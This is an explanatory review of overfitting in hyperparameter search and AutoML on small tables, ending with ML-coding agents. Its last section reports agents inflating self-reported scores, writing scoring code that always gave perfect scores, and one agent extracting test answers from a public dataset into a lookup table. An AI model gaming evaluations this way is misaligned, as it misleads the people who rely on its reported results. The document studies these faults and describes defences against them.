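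These figures alone don't show which search gives the better model, because each search tried different configurations and its regret is measured against the best configuration it tried. When Nagler and colleagues compared the final models directly on test data, both Bayesian tools generally beat random search, but their lead shrank when all three used reshuffled holdouts. A better scoring method may therefore remove part of the apparent advantage of a better search algorithm.

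Early stopping is meant to end the search before more searching does harm. A rule that Makarova and colleagues proposed in 2022 uses the surrogate to estimate the largest improvement still plausible. It stops the search when that improvement is smaller than the standard deviation of the current best configuration's validation error, because the scores would not reliably show a difference that small.

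Schneider and colleagues added this rule to HEBO with five-fold cross-validation. It reduced the odds of overtuning by 42% and its relative size by 24%. On test data, however, early stopping worsened the final model almost as often as it improved it, and most differences were tiny. The rule also requires a reliable estimate of the variance of a cross-validation score, and no unbiased estimator exists. The clearest benefit of the rule is that it saves computing time.

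Recent studies differ on how much protection searches need against overfitting. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) found that validation and test results improved together, and that none of its search methods overfitted enough to need early stopping. In *TabBioMed*, Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) compared the configuration chosen after trying 25 with the one chosen after trying 100, using 94 biomedical tables, some small and some with over 200,000 rows. The longer search improved the validation score but worsened the test score in 497 of 1,882 combinations of model and dataset (26%). The share was 18% for ridge regression and 40% for LightGBM.

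These counts don't show that 25 configurations are better than 100 on average, because they leave out how often the longer search improved both scores. But the same study also compared tuned models with their default settings:

| Model | Tuned version better | Tie | Default better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 87 | 1 | 5 |
| LightGBM | 70 | 3 | 21 |
| Ridge regression | 63 | 15 | 16 |
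| TabPFN-2.5 (pretrained) | 34 | 9 | 37 |

Tuning is clearly worthwhile for a support vector machine, but it brought no overall advantage for this pretrained model. Across all models on two-class problems, tuning lowered the AUC in 31% of cases, by a median of 1.1 percentage points and at most 24.4. The default settings were always among the candidates, so in these cases the search chose worse settings because of a noisy validation score.

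### Choosing the winner more cautiously

A search can also keep its scores as they are and change how it picks the final configuration.

A search can select the configuration that its surrogate model predicts will score best, instead of the one with the highest measured score. Suppose one configuration scores 88% while others with nearly the same settings average 79%, and another scores 85% while its neighbours average 84%. The 88% is more likely to be luck. A surrogate model pulls each score towards those of similar configurations, so it will usually rank the second one higher. This takes no extra fits. Lévesque found that choosing by the surrogate's average prediction improved results beyond what reshuffling had achieved. The evidence comes from support vector machines, where similar settings tend to give similar models. It may not carry over to a search that mixes several model types,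 where similarity is harder to define.

**A search can select a configuration from further down the ranking.** Ng's 1997 method estimates how many configurations the search can compare before picking the best one starts to do harm. It then selects a configuration at a matching percentile of the validation scores, going further down the ranking when fewer comparisons are safe. The method is too cautious when noise is low. It also needs configurations drawn independently, which limits it to random search, and a metric that averages over individual examples, which rules out AUC.

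A simpler cautious rule is to choose the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. On small datasets the standard error is large, so the chosen model may be far too simple. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation of clinical prediction models by Dunias and colleagues, in which this rule could lead to badly wrong probabilities when there were few patients or few cases of the disease. Ordinary five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation was more dependable.

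**A separate selection set** lets the search choose among the finalists on examples it didn't use to compare configurations earlier. A configuration that scored well by luck on the first set has no advantage on the second. But Lévesque found that this made the final models worse, because the selection set took data away from the search. With 80 patients, setting aside 16 for selection leaves 64 for training and scoring during the search.

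**Scoring the top candidates again on new splits** avoids most of that loss. ML-Plan, an AutoML tool that Mohr, Wever and Hüllermeier introduced in 2018, searches on 70% of the training data and then retrains the most promising candidates using all of it. It combines their original scores with the 75th percentile of their new errors, which is a pessimistic estimate. Nagler and colleagues report that this worked better than ordinary cross-validation in both stages. For 200 configurations, a five-fold search takes 1,000 fits, and scoring the top ten with five further rounds of five-fold cross-validation takes only 250 more.

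### Averaging several good models

If the top ten configurations score too closely to tell apart, a search can average their predictions instead of choosing one. The result then depends less on which configuration scored best by chance, and the models' different mistakes partly cancel.

*HAPEns* (2026) describes the most common method, greedy ensemble selection. The software starts with the models it has already trained. It repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the average's validation score, and it can add the same model more than once. If it makes T picks and model j accounts for c_j of them, the combined prediction is

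$$f_{\text{ens}}(x) = \sum_j \frac{c_j}{T}\, f_j(x)$$

This uses stored predictions, so it needs almost no extra training. The main cost comes later, because every new prediction requires running several models.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared keeping each model type's best configuration with averaging the predictions of several, using 51 datasets. For most model types, it tried the default and 200 random configurations and scored each with eight-fold cross-validation. CatBoost ranked first when each model type used only its best configuration. With averaging, two neural networks (TabM and RealMLP) and LightGBM took the top three places. Combining different model types did better still.

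Erickson and colleagues also found that all the models performed much worse with a holdout than with cross-validation. Most models in their cross-validation runs were averages of eight models trained on different folds, so this comparison includes a benefit from averaging as well as from better scoring. A user who runs five-fold cross-validation can get a similar benefit by keeping all five models and averaging their predictions.

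Three of the researchers also develop AutoGluon, which relies on this kind of averaging. The evidence is weaker for very small tables, which this benchmark excludes. In the PMLBmini comparison, AutoGluon did not rank significantly higher than logistic regression.

Choosing which models to average is another search on the same validation data. With 200 models and 25 picks, greedy selection compares 5,000 averages. Erickson and colleagues noticed that the models with the largest weights weren't always the best on test data, and they suggest that the procedure favours models whose validation scores overstate their performance.

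*TabPack* (2026), which averages neural networks with different settings, also treats small validation sets as a possible problem for greedy selection. On TabArena's classification tasks, choosing networks by training loss gave better results than choosing them by validation score. This could mean that the validation scores were very noisy, but the advantage may be partly luck, because the researchers adopted this version after seeing it do well on the same benchmark.

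Stacking trains a second model to combine the first models' predictions. It can learn, for example, to use one model's predictions only for certain patients, but it has more parameters to fit. *PSEO* (2025) warns that combining models can itself overfit and that existing AutoML systems lack effective protection. AutoGluon uses validation scores to decide how many layers of stacking to build, which adds another choice based on noisy scores. For a table of 100 rows, a plain average of a few good configurations is probably safer than stacking because it has no weights to learn, but none of these studies tests that directly.

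### Reporting an honest score

Even a careful search reports an inflated winning score. Nested cross-validation corrects this by testing the complete search on patients it has never used. For 100 patients, the steps are:

1. Cut the data into five outer parts of 20 patients.
2. Set one part aside and run the whole search on the other 80 patients, including data preparation, column selection and five-fold cross-validation of every configuration.
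3. Refit the winner on those 80 patients and score it once on the 20.
4. Do the same for the other four parts and average the five scores.
5. Run the search once more on all 100 patients to produce the model for actual use.

With 200 configurations, the five outer searches take 5,000 fits and the final search takes 1,000. Because the outer searches may choose different configurations, their average score measures how well the search procedure works, not any single configuration. It usually slightly underestimates the final model's performance, because that model trains on all 100 patients. Choosing the outer model with the highest score as the final model would bring back the selection bias the procedure was meant to remove.

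Eve and colleagues argue more generally that tuning is part of the method being tested, so a search that often picks configurations that did well by chance should get a lower score. This works only if the search uses only training data and, when the data are grouped, both the outer and inner splits keep each group together.

Benchmarks already use nested cross-validation. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues use five outer folds and usually three inner ones for datasets of up to 500 examples. Erickson and colleagues use 30 outer splits and eight inner folds for datasets with fewer than 2,500 examples. With 201 configurations, that requires 48,240 fits per model type.

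Bootstrap bias correction is a much cheaper alternative. It reuses the predictions from one ordinary cross-validated search:

1. For every configuration, save the prediction for each patient from the fold model that did not train on that patient. With 100 patients and 200 configurations, this gives a table of 100 rows and 200 columns.
2. Draw 100 patients from the table at random with replacement. On average, about 63 different patients are drawn and 37 are left out.
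3. Find the configuration with the best score on the drawn patients.
4. Record that configuration's score on the patients left out.
5. Repeat this several hundred times and average the recorded scores.

The final model is still the configuration that scores best on the full table, refitted on all the data. In the example of 50 equally good configurations, winning on the drawn patients is unrelated to performance on the patients left out, so the corrected score would average about 80% instead of 84%. The correction adds no model fits, so 200 configurations with five-fold cross-validation still require 1,000 fits.

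However, the correction repeats only the final choice, not the search. A Bayesian or evolutionary search has already used all 100 patients' scores to decide which configurations to try, and the correction can't remove that influence. Nested cross-validation avoids the problem by starting a new search for every outer part.

Neither method improves the model or removes the uncertainty that comes from having only 100 patients. Fregonara and colleagues found that even tuning directly on the test set raised accuracy only mildly compared with the variation between data splits. Even an unbiased average score should therefore be reported with the spread of scores across splits. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare, of which fewer than 14% reportedly took even the basic precaution of cross-validation.

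## How can people constrain and steer the search?

People can limit what a search may build, tell it which settings they expect to work, and take apart the pipeline it returns. These controls can make a search faster or its result simpler, but there is little evidence that they improve test scores on small datasets or make results more repeatable.

Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*, point out that someone who receives a finished pipeline still needs to know what the software did and whether the result is valid for the task. In concrete terms, an AutoML tool is controllable if a user can:

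- limit what the search may build, for example by ruling out neural networks
- tell the search what people already know about good settings
- inspect the result and change parts of it
- rely on the time limit, unlike users of Orcetra, which typically took twice as long as it was supposed to.

Many experts still tune models by hand, partly because automated tuning gives them too little control, according to *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Fehring, Wever and colleagues, 2025).

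### Smaller search spaces and grammars

A grammar is a set of rules for building valid pipelines. It has a start symbol, placeholders, and rules for replacing each placeholder until only real components remain. A small one could look like this:

- PIPELINE → FILL, SCALE, MODEL
- FILL → mean or median
- SCALE → none or standard
- MODEL → logistic regression or decision tree

These rules allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pipelines, and none scales the columns after fitting the model. *Automatic Machine Learning by Pipeline Synthesis using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses such rules to encode the usual order of cleaning, then transformation, then modelling.

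A grammar guarantees valid pipelines, but the search space can still be large. If each model in the example also has two settings with ten values each, the 8 pipelines become 800 configurations. *Integrating Hyperparameter Search into Model-Free AutoML with Context-Free Grammars* (2024) warns that adding settings to a grammar makes the space grow exponentially. The grammar in *Evolution of Scikit-Learn Pipelines with Dynamic Structured Grammatical Evolution* (2020), adapted from RECIPE's, has 89 rules and allows more than 9.39 × 10¹⁷ combinations, not counting continuous settings. TPOT users can choose a stricter template, such as "Selector-Transformer-Classifier", which allows only those three steps, in that order (*AMLB*, 2022).

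A smaller search space should help on small datasets because fewer candidates can win by luck. In the earlier example with correlated errors on 100 examples, trying 10 configurations inflates the winning score by 2.8 points, compared with 5.4 for 500 configurations. But the restriction may exclude the best model.

Kedziora, Nguyen and colleagues studied this trade-off with 30 types of model on 20 datasets in *On Taking Advantage of Opportunistic Meta-knowledge to Reduce Configuration Spaces* (2022). They ranked the models by their results on earlier datasets, kept only the top few, and ran the search again. Moderate cuts worked best. In their earlier work, searching with a single model type was often the best choice but gave very poor results when the type was wrong, so they considered a handful of types safer. They also found that some datasets are so easy that nearly every model does equally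 well, so rankings from those datasets mostly reflect chance and are a poor basis for deciding which models to exclude.

Another option is to let the data determine the search space. The evolutionary tool in *EDCA* (Simões and Correia, 2025) first checks which preparation steps a table needs, so it doesn't spend time tuning a method for missing values if none are missing. It also searches for a useful subset of the rows and columns. Over 30 runs on each of five datasets, its scores were statistically similar to those of FLAML and TPOT, but its final models used much less training data.

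### Trading accuracy against size

A search can also prefer small pipelines without forbidding large ones. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty c for each step:

$$\text{penalised score} = \text{accuracy} - c \times \text{number of steps}$$

Suppose pipeline A scales the columns and fits a logistic regression. It has two steps and is right on 64 of 80 patients in cross-validation (80.0%). Pipeline B has five steps and is right on 65 (81.25%). Without a penalty, the search picks B. With a penalty of 0.5 percentage points per step, the scores are:

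- A: 80.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 79.0
- B: 81.25 − 5 × 0.5 = 78.75

The search now picks A, as it would with any penalty above 1.25/3, or about 0.42 points per step.

Pipeline B leads by only one patient. If the two pipelines disagree on nine patients, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so preferring the simpler pipeline loses little accuracy on average. But the complexity penalty can also make the search reject a better pipeline. If B were truly 3 points more accurate, the search would pick it about 79% of the time without the penalty and 66% with it. If the two were equally accurate, the penalty would lower B's chance of being picked from 50% to 34%.

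TPOT treats accuracy and size as two separate goals, so nobody has to choose c. It looks for the Pareto front, which is the set of pipelines that no other pipeline beats on one goal without being worse on the other. A and B would both be on it. Olson, Urbanowicz and colleagues (2016) introduced this version in *Evaluation of a Tree-based Pipeline Optimization Tool for Automating Data Science*. Their search used both goals to breed new pipelines but returned the most accurate pipeline of the whole run, so in the example it would still return B.

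According to *Layered TPOT* (2018), long pipelines can be harder to tune and understand, slower to evaluate and more prone to overfitting. Olson and colleagues compared ordinary TPOT, TPOT with the size objective, and a random search over pipelines on 360 simulated genetic datasets with 200 to 1,600 records. In most cases, all three were about equally accurate. The size objective produced more compact pipelines without losing accuracy, but the results don't show that it prevented overfitting.

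The reported accuracies may also be too high. Olson and colleagues describe using a 25% holdout both to score pipelines during the search and to report results, but they don't make clear whether the two holdouts contained different records. With 200 records, a 25% holdout contains only 50.

Limiting size can also help runs finish within the time limit. On some of the nine real datasets in the same study, no random-search run finished within 120 hours.

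### Telling the search what experts believe

An expert may know that a learning rate near 0.01 usually works. A prior expresses this belief by assigning each configuration a number, which is higher where the expert expects good results. Souza, Nardi and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization with a Prior for the Optimum*, argue that people find it easier to specify such a prior than to describe how the score varies across the whole search space.

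Bayesian search chooses its next configuration by an acquisition value, which estimates how useful it would be to try that configuration. *πBO* (2022) multiplies this value a(λ) by the prior π(λ), with an exponent that shrinks as the number of trials t grows:

$$a(\lambda)\,\pi(\lambda)^{\beta/t}$$

If β is 10 and the expert rates one configuration at 1 and another at 0.1, the second one's acquisition value is multiplied by 0.1 at trial 10 and by 0.79 at trial 100. By trial 100, the search therefore depends mostly on the scores rather than the expert's belief.

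Fehring and colleagues extend this in their tool, DynaBO, by letting users add beliefs during the search. Each belief's influence fades from the moment the user adds it. A safeguard samples configurations from the region the user suggests and from around the current best configuration, then uses the surrogate model to estimate how promising each group is. If the user's region looks clearly worse, the tool rejects the belief. Fehring and colleagues suggest showing the rejection as a warning that the user can overrule.

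Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HapBO*, use a belief that doesn't fade but has limited influence. A language model translates a plain-language description into a fixed format, and ordinary code turns that into a belief π between 0 and 1. The search then multiplies the acquisition value by

$$(1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\pi(\lambda)$$

where α is the level of trust, at most 0.9. Even a configuration with a belief of 0 keeps at least a tenth of its acquisition value, so a wrong belief can delay a good configuration but can't exclude it.

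*PriorBand* (2023) directly tested the effect of wrong beliefs, using a method based on Hyperband, which trains many candidates briefly and continues only with the promising ones.

| Method | With a helpful belief | With a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| πBO | Much better than the same search without a prior | Recovered to about the same result |
| PriorBand | As good as Hyperband or better throughout | Recovered to match Hyperband, although the belief pointed to the worst of 50,000 random configurations |
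| DynaBO | Usually better than ordinary Bayesian search | Performance fell, but the safeguard reduced the harm on all but one task |
| HapBO | Lowest average error among the main methods compared | Could still do worse than ordinary Bayesian search when there were few trials |

HapBO's test covered 40 tuning tasks with ten seeds each. With helpful beliefs, the selected configurations had an average validation error 0.0026 above that of the best known configuration, compared with 0.0092 for ordinary Bayesian search. More than two thirds of this improvement came from random forests, and there was none for logistic regression or gradient boosting.

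A wrong prior belief can also waste computing time. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) analyses a search that repeatedly drops the weaker candidates. A misleading prior increases the computation this search needs, but not beyond the budget fixed in advance.

The beliefs in these experiments mostly didn't come from people. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) describes a common way to build a "good" prior, which starts by evaluating 100,000 random configurations on the benchmark itself and placing the belief near ones that did well. HapBO's beliefs about the 40 tuning tasks came from a language model. Giroux and colleagues tested human knowledge on a different problem, finding the best places to stimulate a rat's motor cortex. With one informative sentence from an expert, the search matched the final result of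 ordinary Bayesian search in less than half the usual number of trials. The language model's own knowledge didn't improve the search there.

None of these comparisons examines small datasets separately, and HapBO's tuning results are validation errors. Finding a low validation error sooner is less useful when that error is mostly noise. In principle, though, expert knowledge should matter most when data are scarce. Suppose an expert expects setting A to be b points better than setting B, with an uncertainty of s_b, and the validation scores put A ahead by v points with a standard error of s_v. If both errors are normal and independent, the best combined estimate of A's lead is

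$$\frac{b/s_b^2 + v/s_v^2}{1/s_b^2 + 1/s_v^2}$$

If the expert expects A to lead B by 3 points, give or take 2, and A scores 2 points lower with a standard error of 4, the combined estimate still has A ahead by 2 points. With a hundred times as much data and the same observed gap, the standard error falls to 0.4 and the combined estimate has B ahead by 1.8 points.

On a small dataset, a sound belief can therefore outweigh a misleading score, but a wrong belief can also override an accurate score. The methods in the table use beliefs to choose what to try next, then keep the configuration with the best measured score, so beliefs offer little protection against selecting a configuration that scored well by chance.

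### Removing parts to see which matter

Structural sensitivity analysis examines a pipeline by changing one part at a time. Nikitin and colleagues added it to FEDOT, an evolutionary AutoML tool that builds branching pipelines, and called the result EVOSA. For each step, they calculate

$$S = 1 - \frac{Q(\text{pipeline})}{Q(\text{pipeline without the step})}$$

where Q is a quality score such as F1. If the pipeline scores 0.80 with a step and 0.82 without it, S is 0.02 and removing the step seems to help. If it scores 0.70 without the step, S is −0.14 and the step seems useful. The software makes the same calculation for replacing a step and for removing or moving a connection. Every few generations, it applies this analysis to the best pipelines in the population.

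EVOSA's main benefit was speed. On average, it took 19.5% less time than plain FEDOT to settle on a result, and the gains were clearest on small and medium datasets. On credit-g, a table of 1,000 loan applicants, the time fell from 13,108 to 3,741 seconds. Nikitin and colleagues found no significant difference in F1 scores on any of the datasets where they tested for one.

They also report that the standard deviation of F1 between runs fell by about 6% on average, which they take as evidence of greater stability. But the standard deviation fell on 19 datasets, rose on 8 and stayed the same on 7, with individual changes ranging from a 64% decrease to a 71% increase. Treating the 34 datasets as independent gives a 95% interval for the average change from roughly a 15% decrease to a 2% increase, so the apparent gain in stability could be due to chance.

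The evidence that the pipelines are simpler is also mixed. Nikitin and colleagues cite faster prediction on most datasets as a sign of lower complexity, but their table shows faster prediction on 14 datasets and slower prediction on 19. The analysis does show users which parts of a pipeline seem to matter, but its results are noisy on a small dataset, because removing a step may change the prediction for only one or two patients.

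### Expert review in a study of 74 patients

In *Expert-augmented automated machine learning optimizes hemodynamic predictors of spinal cord injury outcome*, Chou, Torres-Espin and colleagues (2022) combined AutoML with medical knowledge to predict whether a patient's injury grade would improve before discharge. They had data on 74 patients, 39 of whom improved, with 46 columns of measurements, many of them summaries of heart rate and blood pressure during surgery.

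The researchers, some of whom worked for DataRobot, used the company's commercial tool. It required at least 100 rows, so they entered every patient twice and kept both copies in the same fold to avoid testing a model on patients in its training data. They repeated ten-fold cross-validation 25 times with different splits and averaged the results.

Next, they repeatedly removed the columns that mattered least to the predictions. For a gradient-boosting model, this automatic process dropped the column for how many minutes a patient's average blood pressure was below 76 mmHg. Medical experts and earlier researchers considered low blood pressure important for recovery, so the team reran the process and made it keep that column.

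| Model | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all 46 columns | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, 9 columns | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Gradient boosting, all 46 columns | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gradient boosting, automatic column selection | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Gradient boosting, 11 columns including the experts' choice | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The experts' column improved log loss from 0.52 to 0.48 and left the AUC unchanged. Removing columns helped much more, but the reported gain is probably somewhat inflated. The researchers chose the number of columns using the same cross-validation scores they reported, so every patient's data had already influenced that choice.

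Averaging over repeated splits made the results more stable. For logistic regression, the confidence interval for log loss narrowed from 5.2% of the mean with two repetitions to 1.9% with 25. These intervals only measure variation due to how the data were split, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a different sample of 74 patients.

Chou and colleagues also measured how much the ranking of the columns changed, by adding up the number of places each column moved:

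$$\text{FRI} = \sum_i \left|\text{rank}_{p,i} - \text{rank}_{q,i}\right|$$

Here p and q are two rankings. For logistic regression, this feature rank instability fell from 174 with two repetitions to 13 with 25 repetitions. The measure exaggerates the improvement because it compares the average of 24 repetitions with the average of the same 24 plus one more. Two separate sets of 25 repetitions could differ by much more than 13 places. The stability came from repeating the splits, not from the experts' change.

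The researchers then tested both reduced models on 59 patients from 2015 onwards, 14 of whom had improved.

| Model | Improved patients identified | Other patients identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13 of 14 | 15 of 45 | 47% |
| Gradient boosting with the experts' column | 9 of 14 | 14 of 45 | 39% |

Predicting no improvement for everyone would have been right for 76% of these patients. Chou and colleagues attribute the poor results to changes in care. Hospital staff had begun operating sooner and working harder to prevent low blood pressure. As a result, few of the later patients had spent a long time below 76 mmHg. The experts had good medical reasons to keep the column that recorded this time, but the changes in care had affected what it measured. The study doesn't report how the model without the column performed on the later patients, so it can't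 show whether the experts' choice helped or hurt there.

### Logs and human decisions in 2026 systems

Some recent systems record every configuration so that people can check the search afterwards. *A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization* lists all its configurations in advance, runs more than 18,000 of them on two health datasets, and saves the settings, predictions and scores of each. People can then use the logs to study which components matter and which are redundant.

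The framework treats the seed and the share of data held out for testing as choices in the search, alongside the model and its settings, so picking the best combination can mean picking an easy test set. The best macro-F1 on the Pima diabetes data was about 0.88, far above the seed averages of 0.65 to 0.67 quoted earlier. Those averages may include weaker configurations, so luck may not explain the whole gap. On the stroke data, the researchers used the logs to design another experiment that repeated examples of the rare class, and the best macro-F1 rose from 0.656 to 0.677. That gain is slightly smaller than the standard deviation between seeds on the Pima data.

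*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) requires a language model to record in the log, before each run, a hypothesis and a numerical result that would count as failure. This makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing score afterwards, but it doesn't make the score less noisy.

Other systems leave certain decisions to people. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which automates whole research projects, offers seven levels of involvement, from no human input to approval at every stage. It is based on the idea that human judgment helps most at a few important points, such as designing an experiment. *From Intent to AI Pipelines* (Ali, Galasso-Carbonnel and Sahraoui, 2026) presents a system that asks a scientist about the problem and the available computers before it proposes a pipeline and writes the code. The system produced models competitive with expert-built ones on several tasks, but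 did worse at grouping texts. It makes a single pass, so it doesn't choose among many candidates and end up with one that scored well by chance. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the user's decisions from that of the language model.

The most detailed account of human control is *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026), a paper from Meta about agents that rewrite the code of a model for ranking search suggestions. In each round, the agents train about seven changed versions of the model alongside a "variance probe", a run that shows how much results vary from training alone. They accept a change only if it beats the probe by at least 0.0005 on a weighted error measure. Li and colleagues based this threshold on the average difference between earlier probe runs. The agents tried 1,097 changes and kept 325.

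This is a sensible use of repeated runs, but the threshold is lenient. If the differences between identical runs are normally distributed and the threshold equals their average size, a change with no effect has about a 21% chance of passing. The acceptance rate was 29.6%, so many accepted changes may have had no effect. Li and colleagues treat the acceptances as search decisions and note that some of the changes they kept increased the error.

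Engineers set the objective, redirected the agents when they got stuck, and reviewed the final model. They then ran a live test, in which the new model increased search volume by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 points. The new model also made the page slower to load, which the agents' objective didn't take into account. The live test is good evidence that the complete process improved the model, but it doesn't show how much the human decisions or the variance probes contributed, because there was no comparison without them.

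The same check is practical for a small table, where rerunning an unchanged pipeline may take seconds. But Meta's runs all used the same large evaluation sets, so the probes measured only the variation from training. With 100 patients, the reruns also need new splits, because the choice of patients usually affects the score more than the seed does.

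## Do AI agents that write machine-learning code have the same problem?

They do, because an agent built on a language model also tries many candidates and keeps the one with the best validation score. There is a second problem, which is that the agent often writes the scoring code too, so a program can win because its scoring was lenient or wrong. Most of the evidence comes from datasets with thousands of examples, so little of it applies directly to tables of 100 rows.

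### How an agent searches over programs

An ordinary AutoML tool combines components from a fixed list. An agent writes whole programs, which can create new columns, train several models and combine them in any way the language model can express in code. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MLEvolve*, use a typical loop:

1. The language model writes a first program from a description of the task.
2. The software runs it and collects the validation score or the error message.
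3. A search rule picks one of the earlier programs.
4. The language model revises that program, and the new version goes back to step 2.

An agent can use any of the familiar search rules. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, compared greedy, tree and evolutionary searches on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its test score would have won one against the human entrants. Their best combination of search rule and instructions raised the rate of winning medals from 39.6% to 47.7% on an easier subset of the tasks.

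The follow-up system, AIRA2, uses evolutionary search. It ranks its N programs by score and picks the one with rank r as a parent with a probability proportional to

$$(N - r + 1)^{1/T}$$

where T is set to 0.2, so the exponent is 5. In a population of 20, the top program is then the parent about 26% of the time, compared with 5% if the choice were random. Only ranks matter, so a program that leads by a lucky hair gets as many offspring as one that leads by a mile.

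In MLEvolve, tree search gives a program a reward of −1 if it fails, 1 if it runs, and 2 if it beats the best score in its branch. This caps the reward for an absurdly high score. But that score also becomes the best in its branch, and programs with valid scores may never beat it.

### When agents mark their own work

Toledo and colleagues found that medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had chosen each final program by its test score instead of its validation score. The agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted. But better validation couldn't close the whole gap, because choosing by test score also favors programs that scored well on the test data by chance.

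*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) attributes the gap to several causes. Agents reported their own scores and could inflate them. The same validation data was used both to guide the search and to make the final choice. Each program drew its own random data split, so some were tested on easier data than others. There were also bugs, including scoring code that gave a perfect score whatever the data, so no real improvement could register afterwards.

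The last two faults rarely arise in ordinary AutoML, where the same tested code scores every configuration. When each program includes its own scoring code, the search also selects among scoring methods and will tend to favour lenient ones.

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) let agents work for 24 hours per task. They ranked programs by percentile among human entrants and measured how far the submitted program fell below the best one available. The gap was 6.8 points when the agent started afresh for every program and 1.9 points when it worked in one long session. The researchers think the gap was smaller in the long session because the agent reused the same validation code throughout.

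Adding more agents can bring the problem back. The table shows medal rates on 14 of the tasks.

| Set-up | Program chosen by validation score | Program chosen by test score | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% | 4.7 |
| One agent that can delegate work | 45.2% | 47.0% | 1.8 |
| Three separate agents | 52.4% | 60.7% | 8.3 |
| Three agents that exchange messages | 33.3% | 53.0% | 19.7 |

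Three separate agents produced about as many medal-winning programs as one agent, but were worse at recognising them, probably because each agent validated in its own way and their scores weren't comparable. The 95% intervals extend roughly 7 to 10 points either side of each rate, so only the drop in the last row is clearly more than chance.

### AIRA2's fixed and hidden scoring data

Hambardzumyan and colleagues took scoring out of the agents' hands. Before each search, they split the labelled data once and used the same split for every program and every run:

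- The agents train on 80% of the examples.
- Separate software scores each program on another 10%, and the search uses these scores. The agents see the score but not the labels.
- The last 10% plays no part in the search. The software uses it only to choose the final program.

The system was tested on 30 Kaggle tasks, normally with three runs per task. A percentile rank of 76 means the program beat about 76% of the human entries.

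| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the scoring scheme | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Without evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Full system with a newer language model | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

The standard errors are between 3.2 and 4.3 points. The extra two days of searching added 4.2 points with the scoring scheme and none without it. At 24 hours, removing the scheme lowered performance by more than upgrading the language model from Gemini 3.0 to Gemini 3.1 raised it.

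The scheme had a large effect in both the paper's table and its text, though the figures differ. In the table, it added 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours. The text gives 13.0 and 18.4 and doesn't explain the difference. The two sets of figures may average over different runs, since the medal percentages for the version without the scheme all fit a total of 101 runs, while three runs of each of 30 tasks would make 90.

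The row without evolution is relevant to the earlier question of whether evolutionary search is worthwhile when scores are noisy. In that version, the agents wrote each program from scratch and the software chose the best one on the selection data. Performance levelled off at 65, while evolution with consistent scores kept improving. Brilliantov and colleagues found a smaller difference. Their best rule for building on earlier programs beat independent attempts by 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

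### Noise or memorisation?

Earlier work reported that agents got worse during long searches and called this overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the decline when agents scored themselves, but concluded that noisy, inconsistent scoring caused it.

Test results kept improving as the search went on, even when the final program was chosen by its score on the 10% of examples used for scoring. The researchers argue that these results would have worsened if the search had gradually adapted to those particular examples. Choosing by the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference. With either choice, the final program was about 4 percentile points short of the best one available at 24 hours, and slightly closer at 72.

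In Schröder and colleagues' terms, this is evidence against adaptive overfitting but not against selection-based overfitting, which is the harm from picking the top score in a noisy list. The conclusion "noise, not overfitting" therefore applies only to adaptive overfitting.

The experiment also can't show which part of the scheme helped, because removing the scheme changed at least four things at once: who ran the scoring code, whether all programs faced the same split, whether agents could see the labels, and whether the final choice used separate data. The small difference between the two ways of choosing suggests that the separate selection data contributed little.

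The full system was already 16.5 points ahead after three hours, a larger lead than it had at 24 hours. Something about self-scoring therefore hurt results from the start, and buggy or inconsistent scoring code would explain that better than gradual adaptation to the validation data.

Hiding the labels protects a score only if the agent can't find them elsewhere. On a different set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read all the code and found problems in five of the 11. In the worst case, the agent had downloaded the public dataset behind a financial question-answering task, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. An unpublished hospital dataset of 100 patients doesn't carry this risk, but a well-known public dataset might.

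### How little the agents need to know about the validation data

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) asked why agents that check hundreds of models against the same validation data don't overfit it more. They argue that this is because successful strategies are short. An agent may see many scores, but it ends up with a handful of familiar choices, which can't contain much information about individual validation examples.

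They tested this in two ways on eight datasets, with agents based on Claude Opus.

In the first test, an agent searched freely and received a numerical score for each model. A second agent then compressed the winning strategy into a note of 32 tokens, or word fragments. A third agent had to rebuild the model from only this note and the training data. Its validation result was no more than 5% worse than the original in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty note, the third agent did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the note carried useful information.

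One language-model strategy with about 30 non-default choices lost no performance when compressed to a 16-token note. An 8-token note omitted the batch size and two network details, and performance fell sharply.

In the second test, the searching agent received only one bit of feedback after each attempt, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, it matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores. Knowing the exact score seems to have helped little on these tasks.

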